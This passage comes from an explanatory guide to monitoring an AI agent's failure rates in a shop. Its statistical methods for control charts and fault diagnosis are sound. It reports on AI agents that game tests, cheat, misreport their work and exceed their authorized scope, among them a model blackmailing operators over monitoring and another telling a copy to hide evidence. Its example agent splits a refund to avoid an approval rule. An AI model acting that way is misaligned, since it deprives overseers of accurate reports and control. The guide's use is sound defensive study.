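| Refunds | 8 | 15 | 20 | 11 | 18% |
| Contract summaries | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| All work | 30 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 2% |

Case 1 looks local and case 2 looks systemic. The operator can measure how strongly each set of counts favours one explanation by asking how probable the counts would be under each. The Poisson formula gives the probability of k failures when the expected number is λ:

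probability = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

The local explanation is that refunds now produce twelve extra failures a month, so the expected counts are 6, 3, 12, 20 and 1. The systemic explanation is that every rate has risen by 40%, which gives 8.4, 4.2, 16.8, 11.2 and 1.4. Both sets add up to 42, so most of the formula cancels out:

local ÷ systemic = (20 ÷ 11.2)^(refund failures) × (1 ÷ 1.4)^(other failures).

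In case 1, with 20 refund failures and 22 others, the counts are about 66 times as probable under the local explanation as under the systemic one. In case 2, with 11 refund failures and 31 others, they are about 57 times as probable under the systemic explanation. With the total fixed at 42, each additional refund failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of local to systemic by 2.5. The counts favour the local explanation if there are 16 or more refund failures, and the systemic one otherwise.

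The Poisson formula is meant for rare events, but half of the refunds failed in case 1. The binomial formula, which accounts for the number of audits, gives ratios of about 340 to 1 and 370 to 1, so the Poisson approximation is conservative here.

A more serious problem is that the operator may have singled out refunds only after seeing the counts. If a local fault was equally likely to appear in any of the five classes, the 66 to 1 in case 1 falls to about 13 to 1. In case 2, the best local explanation is twelve extra failures in code fixes, not refunds, and the systemic explanation is favored over it by only 21 to 1.

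It is also possible that nothing has changed. In case 1, the results are about 560 times as likely under the local explanation as under no change. In case 2, they are only about 8 times as likely under the systemic explanation as under no change, even with the 40% chosen to fit the total. If the shop thought beforehand that a month with no change was nine times as likely as one with a systemic fault, it should now think the two about equally likely. The 2% chance in the table also assumes that the expected number of failures is known to be 30. If the shop's only reason to expect 30 is one earlier month, that month may have had unusually few failures, and the chance of such a rise is closer to 10%.

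Even so, case 2 deserves an investigation, and an operator who looked only at separate classes would never start one, because no class comes near its alarm level. Failures rose slightly in several classes at once, which shows up in the total. In case 1, an operator who looked only at the total would see the same 42 failures and might spend the week rereading emails. The shop therefore has to watch both the total and the classes.

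### Charts for watching rates over time

Factories have long used control charts for this job. In the simplest kind, the operator plots each month's result and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the expected value. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, each point has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits if nothing has changed, which works out to one false alarm in about 370 points.

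Such a chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. The upper limit for the shop's total is about 46 failures, so the 42 in case 2 would not cross it. If the 40% rise continued, a monthly total would cross the limit after three or four months on average. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* gives an average of 44 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Extra rules about runs of high points cut this to 10 but greatly increase false alarms.

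A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, also needs about 10 samples. It keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success, but never below zero. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give a version for hospitals whose patients face different risks. It suits an agent whose task classes have different failure rates:

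new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

weight after a failure = ln(R ÷ (1 − p + R × p))

weight after a success = ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)).

Here p is the usual failure rate for that kind of task, and R is the increase in the odds of failure that the operator wants to detect. With R set to 1.5, a failed refund adds 0.31 to the score and a successful one subtracts 0.10. A failed email adds 0.39, because emails fail less often, and a successful one subtracts only 0.015. Over a normal month with 30 failures, the weights add up to −2.5, so the score stays near zero. With 42 failures they add up to +2.4, whichever kinds of task the failures occur in, and a second such month would raise the score further. Because each task has its own p, a holiday surge in refunds won't trigger an alarm by itself.

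The operator also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Hubig and colleagues simulate many runs in which nothing changes and record the highest score in each. If the alarm is set at the score that only 5% of these runs exceed, the chance of a false alarm over a run of the same length is 5%.

Data from a maternity unit in Bristol show the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting problems quickly. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) tracked newborns with poor health scores there. For women giving birth for the first time, the lower of two alarm limits would give a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and take 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a poor score. Raising the limit by half would reduce false alarms to one in 4,420 births but delay detection to 1,300 births. Applied to the births of 2005, the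 lower limit gave alarms at the 755th and 1,387th.

Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, recommended comparing many units on a chart that plots each unit's result against a measure of its precision, such as its number of cases. The chart's limits are wide for small units and narrow for large ones. The shop could plot each class's failures divided by the number expected. In case 1, refunds would be at 2.5, above the upper limit, and the other classes would be at exactly 1. In case 2, every point would be inside the limits, but four of the five would be between 1.3 and 1.7. The operator should therefore check for a shift in the whole group of points as well as for outliers.

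The limits need to be calculated carefully when failures are few. *The probability of being identified as an outlier* (Seaton and Manktelow, 2012) calculates how often a hospital with no real problem would fall above an upper limit meant to be crossed 2.5% of the time. For hospitals with up to 50 expected deaths, the median chance was 3.0% with the usual bell-curve limits, and the highest was 8.4%. With limits taken from "exact" confidence intervals, the median was only 1.2%. The paper recommends calculating the limits directly from the probability of each count, as in the table above.

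Watching more classes also brings more false alarms. With the shop's five alarm levels, the chance that at least one class sets off a false alarm in a given month is about 9%, which works out to roughly one false alarm a year. With 30 classes, each with a 2% monthly chance, it would be 45%. The shop can use stricter levels for the separate classes than for the total, but it will then take longer to notice a real fault. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* applies CUSUM charts to hundreds of implant components and combinations. Its method is meant to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, though part of the method still needs testing by simulation.

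Narrow classes also make real faults harder to see. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most charts for hospitals with seven cases a year missed a real decline. The shop's ten contract summaries are a similarly small sample. Even intensive care units inside the limits may differ for reasons other than chance, according to *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch units. A contract-summary chart that stays within its limits is therefore weak evidence that the agent handles contracts as well as it used to.

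### Signs in the failed tasks

The operator can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data first, which for the shop means checking the grading. If a stricter checker started work on the first of the month, failures could rise in every class without any change in the agent. The operator should also check whether the tasks became harder, since last month's refunds may have come from a sale with complicated discounts.

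If the grading and the tasks haven't changed, the operator can next check the dates in the log. Suppose failures went up in four classes during the month. If four unrelated faults were each equally likely to begin in any of the four weeks, the chance that they all began in the same week would be 1 in 64. A shared start date is therefore strong evidence of a shared cause, and the operator can look for something that changed that week. With only two or three extra failures in a class, though, the start date may be uncertain by a week or more.

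The same mistake in different kinds of task is often better evidence of a systemic fault than any count of failures. An agent can get each task wrong in many ways, so separate faults are unlikely to produce the same mistake. If a refund, a stock entry and a contract summary all contain a date with the day and month reversed, the operator has good reason to suspect a common fault after just three failures. Different mistakes can also have a common cause, as the earlier example of the incomplete order database showed.

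A failure on an easy task is also stronger evidence of a systemic fault than a failure on a hard one. Suppose the agent normally fails 1% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a systemic fault would raise these rates to 20% and 50%. A failure on an easy task is then 20 times as likely with the fault as without it, while a failure on a hard task is only 1.25 times as likely. The difficulty ratings in the log make this comparison possible.

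### Tests that can settle the cause

The easiest test is to rerun the failed task several times on a copy of the shop's systems. A failure that recurs every time has a cause the operator can look for, while one that rarely recurs is either intermittent or bad luck.

A rerun is more useful if the shop has kept an earlier version of the agent, but rerunning only the failures can mislead the operator. Suppose each version has a 20% chance of failing any refund. The shop gives last month's failed refunds to the old version, which succeeds on 80% of them. The old version looks much better, but the new version would also have succeeded on 80% at a second attempt. Both versions should therefore attempt the same tasks afresh, the same number of times, and those tasks should include some that went well.

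The operator can find the faulty part by replacing one component at a time, working through the table of shared components in the previous section. For refunds, the shop could restore last month's general instructions and rerun a set of refunds, then put the new instructions back, restore the old document search and rerun the set, and so on. If only the old document search makes the failures go away, the fault is in the new one, and the table shows which other classes of task are at risk.

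This method can fail when there are two faults at once, or when a fault needs two components together, because restoring either component alone may not fix the problem. The operator should therefore also put the suspected component into the old version that worked. If the failures appear there, the evidence that the component causes them is much stronger.

Large faults are easier to detect with these tests than small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the refund failure rate from 50% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 36 refunds with each version. To detect a drop from 13% to 10%, it needs almost 1,800 with each. The shop can find the fault in case 1 this way, but it will probably have to trace a small systemic fault by looking at the kind of mistake the agent makes.

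The operator should also test classes that seem unaffected, using tasks with known answers that the agent has handled correctly many times. Ideally, these tasks should use the suspected component. If the agent may be misreading dates, 20 emails about delivery deadlines are a better test than 100 thank-you notes. To be 95% sure of catching a fault that spoils one such task in 20, the shop again needs 59 of them. The same tasks are useful when a supplier announces a model update, which a later section covers.

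### How these faults look in practice

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a diagnosis. In early August 2025, users began to complain that the company's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic investigated, and it found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

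| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | New routing from 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some of Anthropic's servers | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| A change in how the model picks each word exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Reversed from 4 September |

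The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

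These faults depended on the model, the server and the platform through which a request arrived, not on the kind of task. An online shop with an agent on Sonnet 4 could have seen a bad email, a bad refund and a bad code fix in the same afternoon, with good results before and after. Such a fault would be systemic but easy to miss in the counts. If 16% of emails were misrouted, and those failed 10% of the time instead of 3%, the overall failure rate would rise only to 4.1%, or about two extra failures in 200 emails. An operator would learn more by sorting failures by hour, session, platform and model version than by task class.

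Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. The decline would have been hard to detect with known tasks too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, it takes 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of hitting even one of them, and that one might still produce a good answer. Fifty requests in a single session would be much less informative than 50 in separate sessions, because they would probably all reach the same server.

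The compiler bug shows that a fault can be present even when engineers fail to reproduce it. Its behaviour changed with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until the faulty change removed the workaround. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. This was sensible, since reversing a change does little harm compared with leaving a fault in place.

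Strange characters are the clearest example of a warning sign that wouldn't show up in error counts. One Thai word in the middle of an English email is enough to show that something is wrong with how the model produces text. An operator who found one would have reason to check the agent's code fixes and contract summaries immediately.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic the following spring, this time caused by faults in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to discard old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug discarded it again at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.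 According to Anthropic, each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

Developers who reached the same models directly, without Claude Code or its sister products, were unaffected, which showed early on that the fault had to be in the harness. The investigators also removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the new instruction. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing, so an operator shouldn't assume that a component is sound just because it passed testing before release.

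Sometimes a decline has several small causes, and an operator who insists on choosing between "local" and "systemic" will miss most of them. When users complained in autumn 2025 that Codex was getting worse, OpenAI's Codex team tested hardware, software versions, instructions and web search separately. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team did find several small ones, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two extra line breaks in each request turned out to be harmless. Usage had also changed. Users were connecting more tools, and more sessions were long enough that the agent had to summarize its own history, which reduced its accuracy.

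Operators can cause such faults themselves. In February 2026, AI summaries of software errors from the company Sentry began failing for 80–90% of requests in its European region. In *Seer fixes Seer*, Dubey traces this to a brief problem with Google's model service and a rule in Sentry's own code that cut off any data centre after six failures in a short time. The rule cut off every European data centre in turn, including one where Sentry was using only 12% of its reserved capacity. Sentry's American system had a safeguard against this that the European one lacked. When two copies of an agent differ in one component, comparing them can provide an unplanned replacement test.

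### What a single failure can and cannot show

One failure is weak evidence about an agent's failure rates. If the agent has attempted a new kind of task once and failed, the exact 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. For a kind of task with a longer record, one more failure is usually unremarkable. If the failure rate for refunds was 20%, a failed refund is 2.5 times as likely when that rate has risen to 50% as when it hasn't changed. It is 1.4 times as likely when every failure rate has risen by 40%, which puts refunds at 28%. These ratios are too small for one failure to distinguish a local fault from a systemic one, or either from bad luck.

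A failure is stronger evidence of a systemic fault when it occurs on a task the agent almost never fails. Suppose the agent normally gets a routine stock entry wrong 1% of the time, a fault would raise this to 50%, and the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that such a fault exists. After one failure, that chance rises to about a third. If the agent fails the same entry again on a rerun, it rises to 96%, assuming the two failures would be independent if there were no fault. That assumption would be wrong if the entry had an unusual feature that always makes the agent fail, so the operator should also try a second routine entry.

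One failure can also be enough when the operator finds its cause. If the agent refused a refund because it followed an out-of-date instruction, the operator can tell whether the fault is local by reading the instruction, without counting more failures. Likewise, a single email with a wrong price may lead the operator to a database that returns incomplete records. The shop then has reason to check refunds and data entry immediately, even if neither has had a failure all month, though it needs more audits to learn how often the database does this. If the agent knowingly broke a rule, the question is instead what it was willing to do.

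## When the failure is dishonesty or rule-breaking rather than inability

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund over £100. The agent has to refund a customer £180, splits it into two payments of £90 without approval, and reports that it followed the refund policy. The customer receives the right amount, so an audit of the payments alone would record a success. But the shop has more reason to doubt the agent's other work than if the agent had misread a price and paid £20 too little.

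An agent has a competence failure when it tries to do the task as asked and cannot, and an integrity failure when it deceives someone, games the check on its work, or breaks a rule it could have followed. An operator can tell the two apart from the agent's instructions, actions and reports, without deciding whether software has intentions.

### Why one dishonest act counts for so much

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. They treat ability as specific to a domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Integrity means following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people keep the same principles from one job to the next. On this view, a miscalculated refund should lower the agent's rating for refunds, while a false report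 about a refund should lower its rating for every task where the operator relies on its word.

Reeder and Brewer (1979), in *A schematic model of dispositional attribution in interpersonal perception*, explain why a single dishonest act weighs so heavily. People assume that a skilled person can do well or badly at a hard task but an unskilled person can only do badly, so they learn more about skill from a success than from a failure. But they assume that a dishonest person may tell the truth when it suits them, while an honest person doesn't lie, so they learn more about honesty from a lie than from a true statement.

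For example, suppose an honest agent files a false report on 1 task in 1,000 and a dishonest one on 1 task in 10. A false report is 100 times as likely to come from the dishonest agent. A true report is only 1.11 times as likely to come from the honest one (99.9% against 90%), so it takes about 44 true reports to cancel out one false report. For skill, suppose a strong programmer fixes a very hard bug half the time and a weak one 1 time in 100. A fix is 50 times as likely to come from the strong programmer, while a failure is only about twice as likely to come from the weak one.

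Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, tested how the type of failure affects attempts to win back trust. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for an earlier client. In one version the accountant hadn't known the tax rules, and in the other the error was deliberate. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was about knowledge, but a denial worked better when it was about honesty, presumably because an apology confirms guilt. An AI agent can produce a fluent apology or denial whatever happened, so neither is much use as evidence about the agent.

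### The case against "false in one thing, false in everything"

Under an old legal maxim, jurors had to reject all of a witness's testimony if the witness had lied about one thing. Courts today generally let jurors decide whether to believe part of the testimony and ignore the rest.

Research on children gives some support to the modern rule. Hartshorne and May (1928), in *Studies in Deceit*, gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, in games and at home. The correlation between two tests of honesty averaged only about 0.23, so a child who copied answers might well be honest about money. This doesn't rule out a general trait. If nine tests correlate with each other at 0.23, the standard formula for combining tests gives their average a reliability of 9 × 0.23 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73. A long record across different situations can therefore be a good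 guide to a child's honesty, even though one act of cheating is a poor guide to the next.

Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about how much moral behavior depends on character. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Critics question those experiments, or reply that a character trait can be sensitive to the situation.

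The calculation with 44 true reports has a more basic weakness for AI agents, because it assumes that a good agent almost never cheats. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and all seven sometimes cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. If an operator's agent could be either of those two kinds, a single cheat is only 3.7 times as likely to come from the worse one. The rates also varied by task, averaging 57.1% overall but 16.3% on classification tasks with no signal to find.

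Cheating is also linked to inability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that most cheated more often as the games got harder. An agent that can do a task honestly gains little by cheating, so the first place to look for cheating is in the classes of task where the agent is weakest. If the shop's agent writes a code fix that only appears to work, this may be better evidence of how hard the bug was than of how the agent will answer routine emails.

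### What training experiments show

The strongest evidence that misconduct spreads comes from experiments in which researchers changed the model themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

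Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Those models behaved normally in the standard tests, so the code alone couldn't explain the effect. The researchers suggested that the effect depended on whether the assistant's behaviour had an innocent explanation.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread from reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. They trained models by trial and error on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The models learned to cheat, and they also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by quitting before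 the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and by the end of training it cheated almost every time.

The researchers then put the model in situations very different from coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules to gain a larger role. Across five training runs, misconduct in these and other tests rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

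In some runs, Jose and Stastny added an instruction that described cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. (They note that another group found no measurable benefit from such instructions.) How well cheating predicts other misconduct may therefore depend on how the developer presented cheating during training, which an operator will rarely know.

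Misbehavior can spread between two kinds of task in either direction. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code checks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

But misconduct in one area doesn't always spread to others. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on well-behaved examples made them behave worse in a related area, such as privacy or gender equality. The bad behavior was mostly confined to that area. The main exception was in Llama models, one of which gave bad answers on privacy 13% of the time after training on safety.

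When misconduct does spread, it may depend on a feature of the request that the operator's task classes ignore. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it was told to format its answers as Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model then gave harmful replies to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. An agent with a fault like the first could write good emails in plain text but bad ones whenever the shop's software required them inside a code template.

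The kind of misconduct varies as well. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of harmful examples and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened. So an operator who knows that an agent's misconduct has spread can't tell from that alone whether to expect false reports or bad advice.

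All these experiments show that heavy training on one kind of misconduct can cause others. An operator who catches an agent cheating has to infer the cause from the behavior, and the incident itself has usually not changed the model. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a broad tendency to misbehave. If agents with this tendency would cheat on the task 60% of the time and other agents 20% of the time, one cheat raises the chance to 25%. That justifies checking the agent's other work, but it is far from the near-certainty that the training experiments might suggest.

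### Whether misconduct in one setting predicts it in another

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, address the operator's question more directly because they tested 24 models as their developers had released them. Their 904 scenarios covered 37 kinds of behaviour, with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who kept pressing. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios.

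Models that behaved well in one way tended to behave well in others. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variance. Ability explains part of this, since the factor had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If ability affects each behaviour only through this factor, controlling for ability lowers the average correlation to about 0.36.

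The sample is small, with fewer models than behaviours. Petrova and Burden also point out that developers may train against many kinds of misconduct at once. As with ability, these correlations between models are less useful for judging an agent the operator already knows. Even the best models were uneven. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 for safety but 4.03 for resisting manipulation.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) followed agents from one task to the next. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Some agents first saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the cheat. On a new problem, with no teammates' work in view, 70% of these agents cheated,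 compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem.

Those agents were still in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close enough to 32% that the difference could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports a similar result in games, where agents that kept their memory between games tended to cheat again once they had started. Much of the tendency therefore seems to come from the agent's context rather than from the model.

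For the shop, a split refund therefore casts the most doubt on the agent's other work in that session, including emails and data entry. Starting a new session removes only some of the risk, since about a third of Vaid's agents cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Cheating also doesn't always carry over from one problem to the next. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where no work was labeled as accepted, cheating reached 30% on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

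These results all come from tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model may act differently when it recognises a test, so its test results may not predict how it behaves when unobserved.

### How gaming spoils the record

An integrity failure in one class of task can also lower confidence in an agent's ratings for other classes, even if the agent is not dishonest again, because it weakens the evidence behind those ratings. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate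 depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the ones that matter most for a high estimate. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.)

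The shop could face the same choice. It recorded 12 failures in 120 code fixes, but suppose a closer look shows that 15 of the 108 successes were written only to satisfy the tests. The failure rate is 22.5% (27/120) if these fixes count as failures, 10% (12/120) if they count as successes, and 11.4% (12/105) if they are left out. The shop should use 22.5% when it decides how far to rely on the fixes, because its website is still broken in all 27 cases. As a measure of skill, 11.4% is too favorable if the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks, because it leaves those tasks out. The log should mark gaming as a separate type of failure so that the shop can calculate either figure.

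The shop then has to work out which of its other ratings depend on checks that the agent could have gamed. If staff compared each refund with the order and the bank statement, the refund record is still good evidence. If they marked data entry as correct because the agent reported that it had checked the stock, those 147 successes are much weaker evidence, even if all of them were genuine. To find out how much of the record is still usable, the shop can check a random sample of past successes without using anything the agent wrote.

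A low rate of cheating can also mislead an operator, because an agent that gives up early has few opportunities to cheat. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, but it produced no experimental results in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Among the runs where it did produce results, the rate was 46.8%.

### Telling a violation from a misunderstanding

An agent can break a rule because its instructions misled it. In one of Vaid's experiments, some agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, although the instructions also forbade it. Of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left the sentence out, 4 cheated. Agents that saw the system accept a cheat often cited that as their reason for copying it. They may have taken a description of how the grading worked as permission to cheat.

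The innocent reading has limits because those agents could have reported the faulty test instead. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Four questions can help an operator decide which reading fits. The table applies them to the split refund.

| Question | Where to look | Suggests a misunderstanding | Suggests an integrity failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have the rule? | Everything the harness passed to the model before the payment | The rule was missing, or another instruction contradicted it | The rule was there in plain words |
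| Did it restate the rule correctly? | The agent's plan, or its answer to a similar case | It thought the £100 limit applied to each payment | It wrote that £180 needs approval, then split the payment |
| Did it conceal the act? | Its report, compared with the payment log | It reported two payments of £90 | It reported one approved refund |
| Does the act recur in unlike tasks? | Tests in other classes | It happens only with refund limits | It also skips stock checks or rewrites the tests for its code |

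The operator should start with the first question because it is the easiest to answer and can be enough to explain the failure. Even if the shop's instruction file contains the rule, the harness may have dropped the rule while compressing a long conversation. In that case the agent broke a rule it no longer had, and the fault is in the harness. The same fault could affect any class of task with long conversations.

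For the second question, a plan written before the payment is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. If the log has no plan, the operator can ask a fresh copy of the agent what it would do with a £180 refund, though a correct answer shows only that the agent can understand the rule. Vaid notes that even an agent's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of what it did.

The operator should ask whether the agent follows the particular rule rather than whether it has good character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Jose and Stastny found that a model's stated views were also a poor guide to its conduct. They trained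 Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and the model defended that view even under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, its overall misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents.

Concealment is usually the strongest of the four signs, because an agent that has misunderstood a rule has no reason to hide what it did. METR reports that in incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct, which is very hard to explain as a mistake. A false report alone is weaker evidence, since an agent can also lose track of a long task and summarise it wrongly. If the agent also sometimes admits to faults it didn't commit, poor summarising is the more likely explanation.

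The fourth question takes more work. The shop can set up tasks on a copy of its systems in which the quickest way to finish breaks a rule. For example, a stock entry might require a count the agent can't complete. If the agent would break the rule in 10% of such tasks, 29 independent tasks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Hard tasks are best, because agents cheat more on them. The shop should run some tasks as a continuation of the session with the split refund and others in new sessions. If the agent breaks rules only in the continued session, the cause is probably in that session's history.

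The shop can also test for a misunderstanding by rewriting the rule to say that the £100 limit applies to the total owed to a customer, however many payments the agent makes, and then repeating the task. If the agent stops splitting refunds, it had probably misunderstood the rule. If it continues, the splitting is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Telling the agent in general terms to behave well is less informative. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid methods reduced cheating by only 6 percentage points.

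The answers can conflict. If the agent knew the rule and hid the split payment but behaves well in every other test, the shop can use a higher cross-class correlation for tasks that rely on the agent's own reports and leave the other ratings almost unchanged. If the agent breaks rules in several very different classes, the failure is systemic, and good results with email no longer provide much reassurance.

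### When a developer withdraws the whole model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not name them in the published account.

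OpenAI's response covered the whole model, even though these problems appeared in only some of the tests. That makes sense for a developer, because every task requires staying within scope and reporting truthfully, and OpenAI can't know in advance which customers will give the model access to payments or private records. OpenAI also had a comparison between two versions, which is much stronger evidence than one split refund.

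The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but could continue without asking permission and use outside tools even when this was unsafe. Jain said the balance between persistence and staying within limits was difficult to find. An operator who recorded only whether the agent finished its tasks could have seen the failure rate fall in every class of task and concluded that the new version deserved more trust.

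## Setting permissions and checks for each class, and revising them

Whether the shop should let the agent act alone depends on the agent's estimated failure rate, how much harm an error would do, how much time and money a check takes, and how many errors the check would catch. An agent that gets one stock entry in 35 wrong may need little supervision, while one that sends one payment in 35 to the wrong person needs a lot.

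### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of the tasks in a class, and each uncorrected failure costs L on average. A review costs c, and reviewers catch a share d of the failures. Without review, failures cost p × L per task. With review, the shop pays c for every task and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the failures that slip through. Reviewing every task is therefore cheaper when

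p × d × L > c.

The table applies this to the pooled estimates from earlier, with invented costs and a catch rate of 90%.

| Task class | Estimated failure rate | Loss per error | Saving per review | Cost per review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 3.6% | £20 | £0.65 | £1 | Sampled audits |
| Data entry | 2.9% | £5 | £0.13 | £0.50 | Sampled audits |
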